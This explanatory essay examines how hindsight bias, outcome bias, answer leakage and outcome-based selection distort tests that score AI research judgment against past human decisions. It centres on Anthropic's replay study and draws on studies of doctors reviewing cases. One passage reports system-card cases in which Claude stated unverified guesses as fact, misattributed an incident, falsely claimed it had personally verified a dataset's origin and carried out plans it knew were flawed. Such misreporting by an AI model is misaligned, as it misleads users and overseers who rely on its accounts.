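# Hindsight and ground truth problems in scoring AI research judgment against past human work

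## How past human work becomes an answer key

Research judgment, also called research taste, is skill at making open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to work on, which experiment to run next, or which explanation of an odd result to pursue. AI companies and academic groups now try to measure it in language models, and many of their tests use past human work. The tester shows the model the record of a finished project up to some point and asks what it would do next. A grader then compares the response with an answer key, which is usually based on what the human researchers did or what they eventually found.

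Judgment in this sense is separate from the ability to carry research out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on experiment design, classes coding, debugging and running experiments as implementation. It classes choosing problems and experiments, and drawing conclusions from results, as taste. The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah made much the same distinction in an earlier interview, *chris olah on working at top ai labs without an undergrad*, and gave a chemist handling laboratory equipment as an example of technique. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI development, also counts knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end as part of judgment.

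Implementation is comparatively easy to grade. SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. No such tests exist for a decision like dropping a line of work. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, call the evaluation of an arbitrary research decision an open question. One could carry out the model's choice and see what happens, but a single attempt at a TasteVal task can use 40 hours on a high-end AI chip. Finished projects seem to offer a way to avoid most of that computation, because somebody already faced the decision, chose, and saw what happened, and the files still exist.

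### The decision point

A decision point is the moment at which the tester cuts the record, together with the information available and the options open at that moment. Let *x* be the information, *A* the set of options, *a* the option the researcher took, and *Y(b)* the outcome that any option *b* in *A* would have led to. The researcher took only *a*, so the record contains *x*, *a* and the observed outcome *y* = *Y(a)*, but not *Y(b)* for any other option.

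An incident that Anthropic describes makes this concrete. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data. The investigator tried one environment setting (a configuration value that a program reads when it starts) at a time, and in about two hours traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. The investigator in that case was Claude, Anthropic's model. Put a human engineer in its place, add some other steps an engineer might reasonably have tried, and the incident becomes a test question:

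| Possible next step | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|
| Change environment settings one at a time | The culprit flag turned up in about two hours |
| Undo the upgrade, then bring it back in parts | Blank |
| Compare a crashing job with a healthy one | Blank |
| Read the memory dump of a crashed job | Blank |
| Cut a crashing job down to the smallest version that still fails | Blank |

In a replay evaluation, a model sees *x* and gives its own next step. Some versions let the model propose anything, while others offer it two options.

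Recovering *x* takes care because files may have changed later. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026), which covers the replay of workplace records, gives the example of an incident whose status may have been "triggered" or "acknowledged" at the chosen minute. Free-text notes can also mention later events. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving the model a project's files as they stood before a senior researcher stepped in, with the version history removed. Even a perfect reconstruction of the files omits whatever the researcher knew but never wrote down, so the model may face a harder version of the decision than the person did.

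### Four kinds of key

The most direct answer key is the human's choice, *a*. Gong and colleagues reconstructed 13,271 research decisions from the saved code changes behind 599 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They gave models the opening decisions of a project and asked for the next one. A language model acting as judge then scored how closely each suggestion resembled the real decision. It awarded up to two points for acting on the same part of the project and up to two for the same kind of action. The exact setting did not matter, so raising the batch size to 16 counted as the same move as raising it to 32.

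The researchers in that dataset later abandoned 11.5% of their decisions and replaced another 12.1%. If the answer key included every recorded decision, nearly a quarter of its "correct" answers would be choices the researchers later gave up. I would not call all of these mistakes, since a failed experiment can rule something out.

Where a project ended in a discovery, the eventual solution or root cause can serve as the key. SWE-bench works this way, and so would a test built on the crashing jobs. In one project from Sun and colleagues' collection, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the AI agent running the project proposed retesting with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one, and a later audit found that the zeros came from the scoring program, which had skipped the step that extracts answers from the model's text. A root cause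 like this is a fact about the world, which makes it the firmest of the four keys, but it doesn't establish which step made the most sense beforehand. It is reasonable for an engineer to check a common cause before a rare one, even if the rare one turns out to be responsible. This kind of key also can't score a choice between two research problems, because such a choice has no root cause.

Other evaluators use later events, such as publications or citations. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models write research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compare the proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. They concede that a proposal no 2026 paper shares may still be a good direction the field has not yet taken. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) point to earlier work on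 how science operates, which found that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than research quality.

The last kind of answer key is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate model-written research proposals, then scored other models on whether they preferred the same ones. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion and heavy filtering raised the estimated agreement to 77% on the 92 pairs in the final test.

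Real tests often combine these keys. SciΠvot treats the senior researcher's correction as the correct answer and uses each project's later history to select corrections that proved useful. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time. The other 26.6% of choices could be errors or cases where the rejected plan was defensible, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

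### What can go wrong

Hindsight is a problem when a grader lets knowledge of how things turned out affect the grade, through either hindsight bias or outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, when the decider had the same information either way. A grader who has read that a debugging flag crashed the jobs will find it obvious that the engineer should have checked the settings, and may mark down a model that wanted to read the memory dump. Experiments have measured this effect in doctors who review cases with known outcomes. The judge in Anthropic's replay of research sessions that went off course also saw how each session ended.

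The problem of several valid paths arises when more than one option was good but the key credits only one. Any of the five steps in the table might have found the flag. Some test builders allow for this. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research forecasts, lists an average of 4.43 acceptable neighbours for each of its 125 questions about which direction will gain momentum. A longer list helps only to the extent that its compilers thought of the right alternatives.

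The blanks in the table are missing counterfactuals, the unknown results of options nobody tried. Undoing the upgrade might have exposed the flag in twenty minutes or wasted a day, so a grader who calls it worse than the recorded step is guessing. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), on training AI systems to find valuable hypotheses, states that replay can use recorded observations, but an unrecorded alternative requires someone to restore a compatible state and run it. For the crash, that would mean rebuilding the computing cluster as it stood that morning.

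Answer leakage is any route by which the answer, or a clue to it, reaches the model. The engineer's closing note might be in the same log file, or a public write-up of the incident might be in the model's training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a biomedical test, cites earlier research finding that telling the model to disregard what it knows does not work. It therefore uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any tested model, and excludes 95 candidates because they had earlier preprints.

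Search tools can also expose a model to information from after the decision date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and reports that leakage of later information was pervasive and inflated measured performance. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), models had to predict which pairings of drug target and disease would reach a clinical trial. Evidence from a current database improved their forecasts, but for most of the pairings that did reach a trial, that evidence included the trial itself, registered after the decision date.

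These errors bias scores in different directions. Leakage raises them, while a key that credits only one of several good paths lowers the score of a model that took another.

### Five equally good steps

Suppose all five steps in the table are equally good, and the record shows that the engineer took one of them. A perfect judge sees that they are equal and picks one at random. It matches the engineer's choice one time in five, so it scores 20%.

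If the engineer changes settings one at a time in 60% of situations like this one, a model that has learned this habit and always proposes that step scores 60%. That is three times the perfect judge's score, but the model's choices are no better, because all the options were equally good.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *h(b)* be the probability that the human picks option *b*, *m(b)* the probability that the model does, and *v(b)* how good the option is given what anyone could know at the time. If the two choose independently given *x*, then

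match rate = Σ *h(b)* · *m(b)*

quality of choice = Σ *m(b)* · *v(b)*

with both sums running over all the options. The value *v* appears nowhere in the match rate. The two can even move in opposite directions. Add a sixth, worse option, and suppose the engineer has a bad habit of taking it 60% of the time and one of the five good ones otherwise. The habit-learner still scores 60%, now by making the worse choice every time, and the perfect judge falls to 8% (a fifth of the remaining 40%).

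The example was chosen to make matching look like a poor measure. If one option is clearly best and skilled researchers find it 90% of the time, a perfect judge will match them 90% of the time, so a low score does suggest poor judgment. How well a match rate measures quality therefore depends on how many good options there were and how often the humans took one, and these can seldom be determined from the record.

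### Choosing alike and choosing well

A score against past work can therefore bear on whether the model chooses as the human did and whether it chooses well. The match rate measures the first directly, and Baig and colleagues argue that a model that predicts expert judgments well could stand in for researchers' feedback in real work. Measuring the second requires some estimate of *v*, which differs from the observed outcome *y* because a sensible experiment can fail and a careless one can succeed by luck. *rTaste* (2026), a test of early-stage research judgment, offers one standard that does not depend on a lucky result. It holds that a small pilot experiment is worth running only when its result is uncertain but the researcher can still forecast it well enough to base decisions on the forecast.

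A model can also be trained directly to match human decisions. Gong and colleagues trained a small model using similarity to the human decision as the reward, and its average score on unseen projects rose from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4. They also show examples in which the trained model's suggestions look like natural next steps. The model's judgment may well have improved, but the score measures only how similar its suggestions are to what the researchers did.

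Trehan and Chopra test whether models agree with a paper's authors about what to do next, using the authors' choice as a reference point without calling it correct. They built 80 pairs of possible next directions from 19 machine-learning papers, each pairing a direction the paper's authors recommended with one borrowed from a similar paper. A model counts as agreeing with the authors only if it picks their direction in both orders of presentation, so random picking would yield 25%. Eight models from 2025 scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. Ten people who tried a subset picked the authors' direction in 61.1% of 95 choices, but they saw each pair in only one order, so random picking would have yielded 50%.

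In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was worded more like the project description than the alternative was. A program that only compared wording would therefore have scored 80%, higher than any of the models.

Trehan and Chopra then took the 169 cases in which a model had picked the alternative in both orders and asked which direction the original researchers would be more likely to choose. The models still mostly picked the alternative. But GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 switched to the researchers' direction more often with this wording than with other changes to the prompt, which suggests that their answers about what the project should do sometimes differed from their answers about what the researchers would do. Nobody has tried the competing directions to find out which was better.

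## Anthropic's replay of research sessions that went off course

Anthropic's replay study took decisions that had already turned out badly and tested whether a model would have made better ones, whereas Trehan and Chopra measured agreement with the original researchers. The study takes up two paragraphs, a chart and a footnote of *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, according to Scientific American. In the essay, Anthropic argues that AI is already speeding up its own development, and cites the replay as evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step as well as carrying it out.

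### From a session to a score

In Claude Code, a user gives instructions in plain language and Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used the tool for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic identified a detour, where the researcher chose a direction that took the work off course before it got back on track. This produced 129 decision points.

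Various Claude models then received only the work up to the detour, and each proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. A model's score is the percentage of the 129 moments at which the judge preferred its suggestion.

Suppose an engineer investigating the crashing training jobs had first spent an afternoon reading a crashed job's memory dump, and only then gone through the environment settings and found the debugging flag. The session would be cut just before the engineer opened the dump. A model that proposed testing the settings would win easily, because the judge knows the flag was there. A model that proposed undoing the upgrade in parts would probably win too, because the judge knows that reading the memory dump didn't help and has seen no evidence against undoing the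 upgrade.

The published description omits several details that matter for interpreting the scores. It doesn't specify who or what picked the detours, which Claude model did the judging, whether the judge saw each pair of suggestions in both orders, or whether Anthropic put the researcher's instruction and the model's answer into the same format. Without a common format, the judge may have compared a researcher's six-word instruction with a model's reasoned paragraph.

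### The scores and their margins

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The chart covers nine models, the earliest being Claude 3 Haiku, and includes Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models, and Mythos is a more capable class above them. The essay's text gives numbers only for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so the two middle rows below are readings from the chart.

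| Model | Win rate against the researcher | Approximate wins out of 129 | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 51% | 66 | 42% to 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | 55% | 71 | 46% to 64% |
| Opus 4.7 | 59% | 76 | 51% to 67% |
| Mythos Preview | 64% | 83 | 56% to 72% |

The ranges come from the usual standard error for a proportion, √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*), where *w* is the win rate and *n* is the number of moments. For 64% of 129, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, and the 95% range extends about twice that, or roughly 8 points, either way. This formula assumes that the moments are independent. If several detours came from the same researcher, or from the same bug in a shared system, the true range is wider.

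Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.5. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that gap is 12 points, which barely excludes zero. But both models faced the same moments, so a better comparison would count only those where one model won and the other lost. If Mythos Preview won 31 moments that Opus 4.5 lost, and lost 14 that Opus 4.5 won, the margin would shrink to about 10 points. Anthropic hasn't published that breakdown. Neighbouring models in the table differ by only five to seven moments, which is too few to rank them.

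### A ceiling written with hindsight

A line across the chart marks what Anthropic calls a practical ceiling. It shows how well a suggestion can do in this test when its writer knows how the session ended. To set the line, Anthropic had a model read the whole session and write an "ideal" next step.

That makes it a poor target for judgment. In the crash example, the ideal answer is to test the debugging flag first, but nobody looking only at the early logs had a reason to single out that flag. The gap between Mythos Preview and the line therefore reflects both reasoning that a better investigator could have done at the time and information that did not yet exist. A second line, showing how well experts do when they write their best next step from the same truncated record, would help separate the two.

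The ceiling is still useful as a warning. A model that matched it would be choosing as well as someone who knew how the session turned out, so the first thing to check would be answer leakage.

### The check on moments where the researcher chose well

Anthropic also tested the judge for bias by running the same comparison on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, plus or minus 7 points of sampling error.

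This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that a Claude judge prefers whatever Claude writes, because such a judge would have preferred Claude's suggestions in both sets. A judge that always prefers the longer or more carefully worded suggestion would have done the same.

The check also helps with a question that Anthropic doesn't take up: how a model would do across a researcher's ordinary decisions, some of which could be better and some of which are already good. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are improvable in the way the 129 were. If every other decision resembles the 127, the overall win rate is

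*W(p)* = 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This gives 33% at *p* = 0.3, 42% at *p* = 0.5, and 50% near *p* = 0.68. So the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's at least half the time only if at least about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. With sampling error in the two win rates, that threshold ranges from about 0.54 to 0.82. Using Opus 4.5's 51% in the same formula raises it to 0.97.

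The calculation is illustrative. Anthropic has not estimated *p*, and it reports the 20% for the models together, so Mythos Preview's own figure could be higher. Many real decisions also fall between a detour and a strong move. A win rate also counts all wins equally, whether the better step saves ten minutes or a week. At a win rate of 33%, following the model's suggestions would still save time overall if its average win saved more than twice as much time as its average loss wasted. The published scores don't include the size of wins and losses.

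### Choosing moments because they went wrong

Selecting moments by their outcome has a large effect on the scores, even when the judge is fair. Suppose a researcher and an equally skilled colleague each make a good choice 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. The colleague chooses well at 70% of those moments and wins. Both choose badly at the other 30%, and if the judge splits those evenly, the colleague wins 85% of the comparisons overall.

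At the moments when the researcher chose well, the colleague also chooses well 70% of the time. The judge again splits those cases evenly, and the colleague loses the rest, so the colleague wins 35% of these moments. Over all the researcher's decisions, 30% of which were bad, the colleague wins 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 35% = 50%, as two equally skilled people should.

A model can therefore score above 50% on the detours even if it is only as good as the researchers, or worse. In this example, the colleague's two scores also differ by 50 points at any level of skill, as long as the two people are equally good and independent. The gap in Anthropic's data is 44 points (64% versus 20%), so it needn't mean that models are especially good at rescuing sessions and especially bad at routine choices.

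In real decisions, a moment that fooled the researcher may be hard for anybody, which would pull the colleague's 85% down towards 50%. Because the sorting used the outcome, some of the 129 detours were presumably sensible bets that failed, and some of the 127 strong moves may have been lucky.

The same selection would work in the other direction if a replay were built from Anthropic's records of Claude's mistakes. With Claude's move as the one to beat, people would look excellent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released with the model, draws on 886 everyday uses and describes cases in which the model fell short of a competent researcher or engineer. In 41 of the 886, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In one of these, while monitoring a software release, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 and linked the incident to an alert that had fired before the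 release began. The user noticed that the account didn't add up. Anthropic collected similar cases for Opus 4.8 from about 5,600 sessions. In one, Claude told a researcher that it had personally verified which model had generated a dataset, but a colleague of the researcher then established that it was a different model.

Cutting the sessions at randomly chosen instructions would avoid the problem. If reviewers then graded the researcher's choice at each cut using only the information available at the time, the sample would also give an estimate of *p*.

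### What the judge knew

Anthropic's judge had read the ending, so a hindsight effect like the one measured in doctors would push the scores of the two sets in opposite directions. Knowing the ending would make the researcher's choice look worse at a detour, which helps the model, and better at a strong move.

The 127-moment check therefore can't rule out hindsight, because a judge swayed by hindsight would also produce a high score in one set and a low score in the other. Suppose the models' suggestions were exactly as good as the researchers' everywhere, so that an unbiased judge would give 50% in both sets. Let hindsight move the verdict by *h* points towards whichever side the ending favours, and let a fixed preference for Claude add *f* points in both sets. The two results then require

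50 + *f* + *h* = 64

50 + *f* − *h* = 20

which gives *h* = 22 and *f* = −8. A judge with a strong hindsight effect and a slight preference *against* Claude would reproduce both numbers without any difference in quality. That is probably not what happened, since the researchers' strong moves were presumably better than most alternatives. But two percentages aren't enough to separate hindsight from real differences in quality.

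Anthropic could check how much hindsight affected the result by having the same judge score the same 129 pairs without seeing the ending. If Mythos Preview still won about 64% of them, hindsight would be a minor concern. If its score fell to 50%, much of the result would have come from the judge's knowledge of how things turned out. The ending is also useful, because it can expose a suggestion that rests on a false assumption about the system. A judge that hasn't seen it will sometimes miss a plausible mistake, so it would make sense to report both scores.

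The 127 moments also don't fully resolve the same-family worry. Claude models may share subtler preferences than a general liking for Claude's prose. For example, they might all want a small reproduction of a failure before anything else. At a strong move, the ending shows that the researcher's different approach worked, so the judge can overrule that preference. At a detour, the researcher's approach failed, so nothing in the record contradicts the preference. Human judges or models from other companies could test for this.

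In the newsletter *The Capitalist's Conscience*, saanyaojha also notes many caveats, including that Anthropic selected the moments, that the test is narrow and that the judge was a Claude model. But saanyaojha still thinks the result matters, because research isn't mostly eureka moments.

### Untried suggestions, and Claude's part in the original work

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so at each detour the judge compared a step with a visibly disappointing result to an untested idea. A real attempt at the idea might have run into a full cluster, a missing log or an ambiguous result. The outcome of the researcher's step already reflected any such problems.

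The exception is when a model proposes the same step that later got the session back on track, because the record then contains that step's result. These would be the best-supported wins in the study, although a step that worked late in a session, after other clues had come in, might not have worked at the start. A count of these cases would help, but settling the others would require running the suggested steps.

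Claude took part in the original sessions, so a choice labeled "human" may not have been the researcher's alone. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions while Claude makes most of the execution decisions. Those were general users, and Anthropic's own researchers may work differently. If the pattern holds for them, the researcher usually made the decision to take a detour. Still, the researcher decided after reading Claude's summaries of the evidence, and may have been accepting Claude's suggestion.

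The record passed to the tested model may also contain clues. If Claude proposed a better direction earlier and the researcher turned it down, the tested model could repeat that proposal. If the record contains an earlier misreading by Claude, it could instead lead the tested model into the same detour.

The replay also makes the task easier for the models by stopping the session when something is about to go wrong and prompting them for an opinion. In live work, nobody marks that moment, and the model would have to interrupt a researcher who already had a plan. Testers who examined Mythos 5 on biological research found it weak at this. According to Anthropic, it tends to extend whatever framing the user supplies, and it carried out plans in which it had detected flaws. A model could therefore score well on the replay and still follow its user into most of the 129 detours.

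The 127-moment check addresses none of this, since the same conditions held in both sets.

### How far the rise from 51% to 64% holds up

Anthropic says the human's choice serves as a yardstick for comparing models over time, and that the way the moments were selected rules out a like-for-like comparison between Claude and its researchers. It concludes that the result is an early signal of improvement in the judgment calls that AI research depends on. The chart's title, "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?", could still lead readers to see the study as a contest between the two.

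Several of the objections do not apply when the study is used to compare models, because every model faced the same moments and the same human choices. If the selection of detours adds 20 points to Opus 4.5's score, it adds the same to Mythos Preview's, and the difference between them does not change. A uniform hindsight effect would also cancel, as would the advantage that an untried idea has over a failed one.

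Some objections still apply when models are compared with each other, because they may affect newer models more than older ones. One concerns the model used in the sessions, which took place between January and March 2026. The Claude that assisted the researchers was therefore a model of that period, perhaps Opus 4.5 in many cases. When it spotted the better path and the researcher followed it, there was no detour to include. The 129 moments therefore probably over-represent situations that the assisting model handled badly, which would lower its score and make its successors look better by comparison.

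The judge could also bias the comparison if it was a recent model, because its preferences may be closest to those of other recent models. The 127-moment check could have tested this, but only with separate results for each model. If Mythos Preview had also won more often than Opus 4.5 against the strong moves, that would suggest either better judgment or a judge that favours newer models. If Mythos Preview had gained only at the detours, it would be harder to rule out hindsight as the explanation.

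Newer models might also write longer suggestions. A suggestion that lists five things to check is more likely to include the one that mattered, and a judge who knows how the session ended will recognise it. Limiting each suggestion to one action would prevent this.

Leakage is a smaller concern. Opus 4.5 came out before the first session, so it can't have been trained on any of the sessions. Mythos Preview came out afterwards, and the published description doesn't cover whether its training data included internal write-ups, or public reports of the same software bugs.

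On balance, the direction of the trend is believable. The four scores in the table rise in the expected order, and Anthropic's newer models also do better on most other tests. The size of the rise is much less certain, because the 13-point gap has a margin of 10 to 12 points and several possible biases may favour the newer model. The scores also cover only one part of research judgment, choosing the next step in an investigation that somebody else had decided was worth doing. An Anthropic employee whom the essay quotes right after the chart says the remaining human advantage is in seeing the bigger picture beyond the immediate task.

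### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic reported no rerun of the replay in the AI research sections of its June, July and September 2026 system cards, so the series stops at Mythos Preview. In the June card, Anthropic cites the essay but describes the speed-up in its work as concentrated in engineering execution "rather than research judgment", and it repeated that wording in July for Opus 5. This is consistent with the replay result, because a model can get better at proposing next steps before researchers start to rely on its proposals.

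Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports on a different historical test called CoBench. The model being tested gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past moment and has to identify the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model judge compares the answer with the known cause, so it doesn't have to assess whether an untried step would have been better. However, a sensible investigation that ends at the wrong cause gets no direct credit.

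CoBench scores have not risen with every release. Mythos 5 did somewhat worse than Mythos Preview in an early run, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in a later one. Anthropic suspects that the second result is partly an artifact, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations for the same token budget (the amount of text a model may process) and because staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's score as evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace them.

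METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 before their release. In an open-ended research task, it saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Mythos 5.1 generally outperformed the public models on METR's tasks, and did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with plentiful feedback. But METR found Mythos 5.1 to be below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgment, an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments.

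## Doctors reviewing cases whose outcome they know

The judge in Anthropic's replay knew how each research session had ended. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment. Much of the most useful evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals often ask doctors to review a colleague's care after the patient has recovered or died. These doctors do much the same job as a grader in a replay evaluation.

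### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias dates from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened. Different groups got different endings, so most were false.

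| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students told no ending | Average probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four events. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability assigned to it in all 24 comparisons. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. The odds grew by the largest factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

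The endings also changed how relevant students found particular facts. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

The students in this first experiment may not have been mistaken, since a sensible reader could learn of a British victory and conclude that the British position had been stronger than it looked. Fischhoff therefore gave endings to another 80 students and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. The average shift was still 9.2 points, and the difference from 10.8 could be due to chance. In the third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who had not seen an ending. Those who knew an ending shifted their guesses by an average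 of 8.7 points. Doctors face much the same task when they ask what a competent colleague should have foreseen.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes another study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they were later asked what they had predicted, they recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events that had not.

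### Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcomes

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

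Baron and Hershey stated the 8% risk to try to keep hindsight bias out of the result, since a reader who knows the odds is less likely to decide that death was probable all along. The outcome still changed the ratings, which suggests that it affects the evaluation directly. In an ordinary review nobody states the odds, so a doctor can overestimate how foreseeable the death was and then rate the decision even lower because the patient died.

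People can show outcome bias even when they believe outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four showed the bias.

In one of the later experiments, participants rated choices between gambles and also learned how the rejected gamble would have turned out. One man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice got an average rating of 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. If evaluators of research decisions run the untried options to fill in missing counterfactuals, a grader who sees the results may be swayed in the same way.

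In the other experiment, 111 students considered whether to let a fellow student choose card decks on their behalf. A red card won $20 for each of them. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the other deck. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was short of reds, but harder to justify after a red one, so the student who lost had made the better decision. But when the fellow student had won, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. When the fellow student had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

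### How well the two effects have replicated

Outcome bias has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. That gap is 1.10 standard deviations, a large effect by psychology's usual conventions. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

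Baron and Hershey's original gaps for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs are hard to compare because the original participants rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. A grader who sees each research session once, with one ending, is more like Aiyer and colleagues' participants.

The participants also differed on whether outcomes should count. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said they should not. In the replication, the average answer to a similar question was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that outcomes definitely should count. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and even they rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. So part of the large effect probably comes from people who thought outcomes should count. An evaluator can fix that part with clear instructions, but instructions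 are unlikely to remove the rest, because the 44 people showed the effect despite believing that outcomes should not count.

The replication record for Fischhoff's experiments is more mixed. FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists three in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two narrower projects, from 2024 and 2025, combined the experiment with questions about depressive symptoms, and FORRT records both as failures. Hindsight bias has appeared in so many other studies that it would be odd to conclude it isn't real. But its size clearly depends on the material and the people, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a constant 10.8 points.

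### From students to doctors

Hindsight biased doctors too, though they know far more about their cases than Fischhoff's students knew about the Gurkhas. In 1981, researchers gave physicians a case history and asked them to put probabilities on four diagnoses. Some of the physicians first read a sentence that named one of the four as correct. When it named one of the two diagnoses that uninformed physicians thought least likely, hepatitis or a form of arthritis that follows a streptococcal infection, those who had read it were two to three times as likely to favour that diagnosis. There was no such effect for the two leading diagnoses, to which uninformed physicians gave 44% and 29%. If that pattern carries over to research, hindsight will distort grading most when the true cause of a problem was obscure.

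In a 1988 study, researchers collected estimates from 160 physicians and trainees at four clinicopathologic conferences, teaching sessions in which doctors reason through a real case before someone announces the diagnosis. Half of each audience gave probabilities for five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half tried afterwards to state the probabilities they would have given beforehand. This second group gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability on average, so some of the audience probably left thinking the case had been easier than it was.

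The study most similar to grading research decisions is about anesthesia. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured, some temporarily and some permanently. The cases covered eight recognised classes of anesthetic complication. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

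Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings for the same care by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Some of these reviewers may have reasoned sensibly from incomplete information. They worked from written case descriptions, and a permanent injury could suggest that the anesthesiologist had reacted more slowly than the description implied. In the twin cases, though, the severity of the injury was invented, so it was not evidence about the care. The study doesn't establish which ratings were right. Reviewers may have been too harsh when the injury was permanent, too lenient when it was temporary, or both.

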